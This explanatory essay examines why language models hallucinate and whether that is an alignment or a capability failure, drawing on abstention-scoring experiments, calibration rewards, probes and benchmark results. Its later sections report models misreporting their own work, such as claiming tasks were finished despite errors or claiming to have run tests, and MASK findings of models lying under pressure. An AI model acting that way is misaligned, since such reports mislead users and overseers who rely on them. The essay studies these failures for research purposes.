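If these rates are shares of all questions, as the SimpleQA figures suggest, o1 left 37% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. o3 is better on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer lost one point, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26.

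OpenAI attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and said that understanding the cause would take more research. It expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer keys, since o1's reasoning was also trained with reinforcement learning. Willison (2025) noted that PersonQA is an internal test and that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details about it.

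Other results point the opposite way. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, and grouped the models by how their developers had trained them.

| Training | Models | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples of reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | Up on both tests for every model, by 0.6 to 4.7 points |
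| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | Down by 3 to 30 points in five of six comparisons |
| Imitating examples only | 5 | Down on average for every model, by 0.4 to 9.6 points |

DeepSeek-R1 belongs to the first group. In this study, it answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for V3. It did worse than V3 in Li and Ng's study, but both results can be right because recalling obscure facts and avoiding common misconceptions are different abilities.

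Yao and colleagues also measured accuracy without counting abstentions. A model can answer more questions correctly and still make more false statements, as o3 did. The baseline for Qwen3-32B, one of the four models in the first group, was the same model with reasoning turned off, so its gain shows the benefit of reasoning before answering, not the effect of training. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, conclude that researchers still disagree about whether the full procedure increases hallucination.

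### Scoring abstentions separately from errors

Those comparisons change many things at once. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed only the score for abstaining. They trained the same models on the same factual questions, and the same AI grader compared each answer with a stored one. A correct answer always scored 1 and a wrong one −1, while an abstention scored −1 in one version and 0 in the other.

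The training algorithm has the model attempt each question several times. It then makes an attempt more likely if it scored above the group's average, and less likely if it scored below. The size of the push is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score and $\text{sd}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, giving three wrong answers and one "I don't know". If an abstention scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model learns nothing from the group. If it scores 0, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the abstention gets a push of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The table gives the same calculation for two other groups.

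| Four attempts | Push if an abstention scores −1 | Push if an abstention scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | wrong 0, abstention 0 | wrong −0.58, abstention +1.73 |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | correct +1.73, wrong −0.58, abstention −0.58 | correct +1.51, wrong −0.90, abstention +0.30 |
| 2 correct, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | correct +1.00, wrong −1.00, abstention −1.00 | correct +0.90, wrong −1.51, abstention −0.30 |

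When an abstention scores −1, the same as an error, training never encourages abstaining. It has no effect on abstaining when the model always gets a question wrong, and it discourages abstaining whenever any attempt succeeds. This probably explains why abstentions disappeared in Shi and colleagues' experiment, which also scored them the same as errors. When an abstention scores 0, training encourages abstaining if wrong attempts outnumber correct ones and discourages it in the reverse case. The model doesn't need to state its confidence, because its success rate over several attempts serves the same purpose.

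The next table shows the average results on four question sets, three of which the researchers did not use in training. The arrows go from the version that scored abstentions −1 to the version that scored them 0.

| Model and condition | Wrong | Correct | No answer | Fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), from memory | 63.3% → 20.5% | 36.7% → 31.0% | 0% → 48.5% | 68% |
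| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), from memory | 70.6% → 12.9% | 28.6% → 18.6% | 0.8% → 68.5% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1, with retrieved documents | 47.7% → 18.8% | 52.2% → 44.4% | 0.1% → 36.8% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5, with retrieved documents | 50.1% → 14.6% | 47.9% → 37.6% | 2.0% → 47.8% | 71% |

With the checker held fixed, hallucination fell by 61% to 82%. The better fact-checkers described earlier most often removed around 40% of errors, but mainly from long answers, so the two figures don't show which change matters more. Scoring abstentions as errors also made hallucination worse than before training in three of the four rows. For example, Llama 3.1 answered 53.1% of questions wrongly from memory before training and 63.3% after it.

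The models gave 6 to 10 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and developers can adjust the balance by changing the score for abstaining. If an abstention scores $a$, answering has a higher expected score when the model's chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried four values of $a$ with Llama 3.1 on one set of questions, with retrieved documents.

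| Score for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wrong answers fell at every step, but with diminishing returns. Raising the score from −1 to −0.5 removed about 13 wrong answers and 3 correct ones per 100 questions. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 removed about 4 wrong answers and 6 correct ones. About 63% of the answers removed in that last step had been correct, roughly as expected if the model had been 50% to 75% sure of them.

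An answer key keeps graders from approving false answers, but a poor grader can still reject correct ones. When Wei and colleagues replaced the AI grader with a simple rule-based one, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and answered none correctly. Such graders can reject correct answers that are worded differently from the stored one. As with raters who reject true claims, enough of these mistakes make abstaining the best strategy.

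### Rewarding stated confidence

Instead of teaching a model to abstain, developers can have it answer every question and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

$$r = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states exactly $p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best to give its most likely answer and be honest about its chances.

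The squared penalty works because it can never exceed 1. With a logarithmic penalty, which forecasters also use, an answer with an even chance of being right would score an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0, so training would favour the wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions with supporting paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs so that the model could not always find the answer. With an ordinary reward for correctness, the model's calibration error was 0.37, the same as if its stated confidence were always near 100% and its answers were right 63% of the time. With the new reward, the error was 0.03 and accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the ordinary reward raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new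 one lowered it to 0.21, which is still large.

This training hardly changes how many wrong answers the model gives. Guessing a random birthday still has an expected reward just above zero, so the model always answers. But a date given with 0.3% confidence is not presented as fact, so it isn't a hallucination in the usual sense. A developer could replace answers below a confidence threshold with "I don't know", and set the threshold higher for medical questions than for trivia.

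### What answer keys leave unchecked

Someone who attributes hallucination to raters' limited ability to check facts can reply that an answer key covers only the final answer, not the claims a model makes along the way, and that most requests to a chatbot have no key. Hallucination could persist because much of what the model writes still goes unchecked.

Good evidence supports part of this reply. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to faulty reasoning steps. A key can reward a false step if the final answer happens to be right. Yao and colleagues found that models trained only by reinforcement learning sometimes gave a final answer that did not match their reasoning.

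Li and Ng then added an automatic checker that compared every sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. If a sentence in an otherwise successful answer contradicted those passages, training made that sentence less likely. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from answering 38.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully to 58.4%, and its HaluEval score rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Training without these checks worked less well, so checking more of the model's output seems to help.

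However, the reply doesn't explain Wei and colleagues' results. Their questions had short factual answers, so the hallucination was in the final answer, which the grader checked. Hallucination was still common when abstentions scored the same as errors. With the same checking, it fell by more than half when abstentions and errors scored differently.

Training on checked questions also affects how a model handles unchecked ones. In Wei and colleagues' tests, abstention carried over to questions from other sources, and in Shi and colleagues' it carried over from mathematics to general facts. If rewards on questions with answer keys favour guessing, the habit of guessing could spread in the same way. That would help explain why a model trained mainly on mathematics invents facts about people, although raters who miss false claims could make the habit worse.

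### Hallucination rates in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, the test that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, is the clearest independent measure of how the leading models have changed. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 second with a score of 48, between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1. The table shows estimates of how each model's answers divide up, based on published scores and rates.

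| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (late 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (late 2026) | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (spring 2026) | 56% | 37–39% | 5–7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (late 2026) | about 59% | about 5% | about 36% |

Anthropic and Google reduced wrong answers in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 makes fewer errors than Claude 4.1 Opus while abstaining much less, so the improvement comes from greater knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon is only slightly more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, but it declines to answer about a third of the questions, most of which its predecessor would probably have answered wrongly. The comparison understates the gains in knowledge because the late 2026 figures come from the revised, harder set of questions.

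These differences also affect which model seems most reliable. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported that benchmarks showed Carbon was the least likely to hallucinate. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, which excludes the questions a model got right, is roughly 12% for Carbon and 69% for Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly. In an earlier Artificial Analysis list, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because this very small model abstained on nearly everything it did not know.

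Some remaining errors have little to do with obscure facts. Hu and colleagues, who tested models on descriptions of similar scientists, also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, though the short distance makes walking tempting. The Gemini model they tested chose wrongly in 3.6% of cases, GPT in 8.8%, Claude in 16.2% and DeepSeek in 36.4%. Any rater could have caught these mistakes.

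The scores can't show which training changes produced the improvement. Google's results look like those of a model trained with a separate score for abstaining, and Anthropic's look like those of a model that learned more in pretraining, but other methods could produce the same patterns. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that a larger model and more pretraining compute might explain why xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in November 2025. OpenAI likewise reported in 2025 that o3 made more claims, but didn't identify what in its training had caused this.

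## Alignment failure or capability failure

A model's false statement is a capability failure if the model lacked the information to avoid it. It is an alignment failure if the model had the information to avoid or flag the falsehood but didn't use it.

Here, a model knows a fact if it consistently gives the right answer when people ask in neutral ways. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's beliefs in much the same way in *The MASK Benchmark* and leave open whether models believe things as people do.

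Suppose a model says, without any hedge, that someone was born on 7 March when the right date is 12 May. If the model never learned the date, it could not have given the right one, so the wrong date is a capability failure. But if it could still detect that it lacked the answer, the same response also contains an alignment failure, because the model didn't say "I don't know."

A model has the means to avoid hallucinating if it can abstain selectively, declining a larger share of the questions it would get wrong than of those it would get right. Being able to produce the words "I don't know" isn't enough, because a model can always do that, and every hallucination would then be an alignment failure.

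### Four cases

| Case | Could the model have told the truth? | Could it have withheld or flagged the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A misremembered date, stated confidently | Not if it never learned the date | Yes, if something distinguishes this question from those it can answer |
| An invented reference | Often not, and there may be no real one to give | Yes, if it can tell a remembered title from one it is making up |
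| A false claim to have run a test | Yes, because its input includes a record of what it ran | Yes |
| A common misconception | Yes, if it gives the right answer to a neutral question | Not if it is consistently and confidently wrong |

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, which suggests that it assigned each date only a low probability. Someone who sees all three replies can tell that the model is guessing. But when the model writes a single reply, it has no other attempts to compare, so it needs some other sign that it is guessing.

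ChatGPT's assurance that the invented *Varghese* case was real is harder to classify because it fits two explanations. The model may have had no sign that it had made the case up, or it may have had one that it had not been trained to report.

A false claim to have run a test is the clearest alignment failure of the four, because the model needs no outside fact to avoid it. There are exceptions, such as when the record is too long for the model to follow. *The Polite Liar* gives a related example in which a commercial model stated the exact time in Tokyo, then admitted when challenged that it had no access to real-time data. However, models tend to agree with whoever challenges them, which weakens the admission as evidence.

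### Signs of ignorance inside the model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether a model can predict which questions it will get right. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answered each trivia question 30 times. They then trained an extra output to predict the model's success rate from the question alone.

The predictions were measured by AUROC, the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher score than one it usually can't. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

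| Test questions | Predictor trained on trivia only | Predictor trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model's ability to predict which questions it can answer is therefore real but carries over only partly to new tasks. Its predictions may also reflect how hard a question is in general, rather than what that particular model can answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two similarly capable models with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's. Predicting general difficulty would still help reduce hallucination, because a model that abstained on hard questions would make fewer false statements.

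However, when they replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The same model was well calibrated when it chose between concrete answers, including on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Abstaining is more like rejecting every option than ranking them, so a model that is well calibrated between answers may not abstain when it should.

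In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. The table compares these probes with asking the model whether its answer is true, using the same measure as above. The models are chat versions of Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion).

| Method | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, mathematics | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, mathematics |
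|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probes did better than the models' own verdicts in every column, and Mistral's verdicts on its own mathematical answers were no better than chance. Orgad and colleagues also found cases in which the right answer could be identified from the model's internal activity, but the model kept giving a wrong one. If the model could have used that information, these cases would be alignment failures even if the fault is the false content.

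A probe only reads a signal, so it can't show whether the signal affects what the model writes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do I Know This Entity?* by changing the signal. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, on two small Gemma 2 models. One pattern appeared when the model read a name it could recall facts about, such as the film *12 Angry Men*, and another when it read a name it couldn't, such as "20 Angry Men". The same two patterns distinguished known from unknown names across basketball players, films, songs and cities.

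The researchers then asked the smaller Gemma chat model 100 questions about unfamiliar names. It declined to answer nearly all of them when they strengthened the "unknown" pattern, and far fewer when they removed it. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent an answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

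Ferrando and colleagues found these patterns with a tool trained on the pretrained model, yet the patterns controlled refusals in the chat model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have used an existing signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports this interpretation, finding that the larger Gemma 3 tends to abstain when its confidence is low.

### Why a readable signal may not be usable

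An AUROC score doesn't directly show how many right answers a model would lose by abstaining. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and that the signal's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows how many right answers the model would lose if it abstained often enough to withhold 80% of the wrong ones.

| Signal | Wrong answers withheld (of 40) | Correct answers withheld (of 60) |
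|---|---|---|
| None (0.50) | 32 | 48 |
| As good as asking Mistral about trivia (0.66) | 32 | 36 |
| As good as the probe at Mistral's answer (0.85) | 32 | 16 |

The tradeoff in the last row would be worthwhile in many settings, but the model would have to use all the information the probe detects, and it may not be able to. Researchers train a probe on answers already labelled right or wrong. Without similar training, the language model may not respond to that information.

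Timing is also a problem because the signal is strongest at the words that contain the answer, when the model has already begun to state it. A model that drafts an answer in hidden reasoning could check the draft before replying, but one that replies directly can only add a correction afterwards. Before it starts to write, it has only the weaker signal from the end of the question.

The signal also differs between tasks. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one kind of task worked on other tasks only if those tasks needed similar skills. A model that learned to act on its uncertainty about trivia might therefore not do so for legal reasoning.

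A clear signal is not enough if the model doesn't act on it. Moon's small models barely responded to the abstention threshold even when the prompt stated how likely an answer was to be right.

Ferrando and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that a signal can be usable, because changing the signal changed the model's answers. Their artificial pushes were strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point. But removing the pattern reduced refusals without any such push.

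### Honesty under pressure

Most hallucination tests can't separate dishonesty from ignorance because they compare a model's statement only with the truth. MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, also compares it with the model's answers when the prompt gives no incentive to mislead. A typical item tests a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model an incentive to misstate the fact, for example in a press statement. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally, at least three times. If the neutral answers are consistent and the statement made under pressure contradicts them, MASK counts that statement as a lie. If the neutral answers are false, the model is inaccurate but may still be honest.

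The researchers tested 30 models on about 1,500 items. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Of the models with a full breakdown, none was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Cases where a model evaded the question or had no consistent belief did not count as lies.

Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). To check their method, the researchers later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether its statements had been true. Its replies matched the researchers' classification in 83.6% of cases.

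MASK shows that models can state something false while giving the right answer elsewhere, so some of their falsehoods are alignment failures. It provides much less evidence about ordinary hallucination. If a model invents a birthday and has no consistent belief about the date, MASK does not count the invention as a lie. The prompts also push the model towards a falsehood, whereas most people who ask for a birthday want the right one. The models Ren and colleagues tested are also now old. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure. The closest to hallucination is *fabricated statistics*, which tests whether a model invents or manipulates figures.

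### The dispute over knowing and saying

This distinction was central to a forum debate about GPT-4, *is behavioral safety solved in non adversarial conditions*. The original post suggested that RLHF had largely made chat models safe for ordinary use. One commenter replied that OpenAI had meant RLHF to make models say true things, and that hallucination showed it had failed. The original poster accepted this and changed the post's conclusion.

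Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a liar has the obviously better option of not lying, while a confused person may make mistakes even when doing their best. This commenter knew of no evidence that GPT-4 held back anything it knew. Models do find errors in their own answers when asked to review them, but the commenter thought this was because reviewing is an easier task. The first commenter answered that GPT-4, once corrected, often explained the right answer at length, but conceded that it might just have been agreeing with the correction.

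The evidence so far counts against a general claim that there is no gap between what models encode and what they say. Orgad and colleagues' probes extracted more information from small models than the models reported, and MASK found open contradictions. But neither result shows how often a model that gives a false date also encodes the true one. For obscure facts, the second commenter is probably right that the model usually has no better answer to withhold, though abstaining may still be a better reply.

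The same commenter did count lost calibration against RLHF, because the pretrained model had been well calibrated. That is a good point, and OpenAI's GPT-4 charts support it. But some of the damage may be easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF-trained models looked badly calibrated, but that dividing the scores used to compute the probabilities by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that turns 99% confidence into 86%. Applying the same correction to every question adds no information about which answers are right, so much of that information must have survived the training.

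*The Polite Liar* argues that models produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech made without concern for whether it is true, rather than lies or honest mistakes. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, which a model rewarded for satisfying users does not have to do. The paper adds that good calibration would not solve this, because even a well-calibrated model misleads users if it gives uncertain answers without saying that they are uncertain.

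The missing warning can therefore be a fault in itself. The claim of complete indifference is harder to defend, since the Gemma models declined some questions because of an internal signal about what they could recall. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that training does too little to make models use such signals. Under the definitions above, that would be an alignment failure without any intent to deceive.

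Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares models to students who guess in exams and calls the result "a story about alignment". Its author had considered calling such answers lies, partly because features related to deception become active when models hallucinate. Friends objected that the model has no better answer to hide. Thing of Things' *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* also treats hallucination as misalignment. It argues that models can say "I don't know" and can often tell when they are uncertain, and the case for misalignment depends on the second claim.

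One reader of Thing of Things objected that models' sense of uncertainty was poorly calibrated. Another argued that a company that chooses to reward confident answers gets what it asked for, so the company, not the model, is misaligned with its users. This dispute is partly about what "alignment" means. Guessing under binary grading is aligned if alignment means doing what the reward favours, but misaligned if it means doing what developers say they want. The second meaning is more useful here because under the first, a badly chosen reward could never cause an alignment failure.

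### False reports about a model's own work

In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes falsehoods that do not come from missing facts. In his experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, models oversell their work and say they have finished when they have not. In one case, a model ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the task was done, even though the script had printed errors. When Greenblatt later asked about the problem, it turned out that the model had registered the failure.

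He suspects that the main cause is poor grading on tasks that are hard to check. A commenter on the Redwood Research post spelled out the argument that training can favour one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. If a grader can't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, both earn the same reward, and looking finished takes less effort. This applies the raters' limits explanation to a model's reports about itself.

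Greenblatt's examples fit the definition of an alignment failure well. Models usually admitted that work was incomplete as soon as he asked, so they apparently had the information. If they had simply lost track of what they had done, they should sometimes have understated their success, but Greenblatt saw them confidently assert success and almost never express doubt about the quality of their work.

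He adds, however, that he had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, and that he often found it hard to tell misalignment from inability. A reader of Redwood Research's blog argued that judging one's own work is itself a capability that models largely lack. Another reason for caution is Anthropic's finding that as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer, models' errors become more random and less systematic.

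An employee of an AI company replied that current models are still "pretty aligned" in other ways. For example, they do not seem to plot against their training, and they generally admit mistakes when asked directly. But the employee accepted that the problems Greenblatt described were more common than they had thought. The two largely agree about what models do but disagree about how much people should worry. Another commenter thought that innocent mistakes might be more dangerous, because a model that tries hard and fails can convince both its users and itself.

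These are mainly one person's observations, from unusually long and difficult tasks. Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, and one commenter reported that Opus 4.7 already left less work unfinished.

### What better raters could have taught

If a model does not know a fact and has no internal signal that it does not know, better raters could not have taught it to answer correctly or to abstain only on the questions it would get wrong. A perfect rater would reject a false birthday, but that would not help the model with the next person's birthday. Training could only make the model abstain more often on all birthday questions, including those it could answer. Hallucinations of this kind support the pretraining explanation, even if the raters were careless.

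If the model has a usable signal that it lacks the answer, feedback could have taught it to abstain. Its remaining falsehoods are then a failure of training, but not necessarily of the raters' ability to check facts. Raters may notice an error and still prefer it to a refusal, or the scoring may give errors and refusals the same value. Wei and colleagues greatly increased abstention by changing its score while keeping the same grader.

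Raters' limits matter most when the model has correct information that the rater lacks. A rater who sees only the final report can't tell whether the model ran a test it reports, and may reward a false claim that the model could have avoided. A list of the commands the model ran would often let the rater check in seconds. Similarly, a rater who believes a misconception will mark down the correct answer, and the model can learn to repeat the misconception even though it would have answered correctly before the training.
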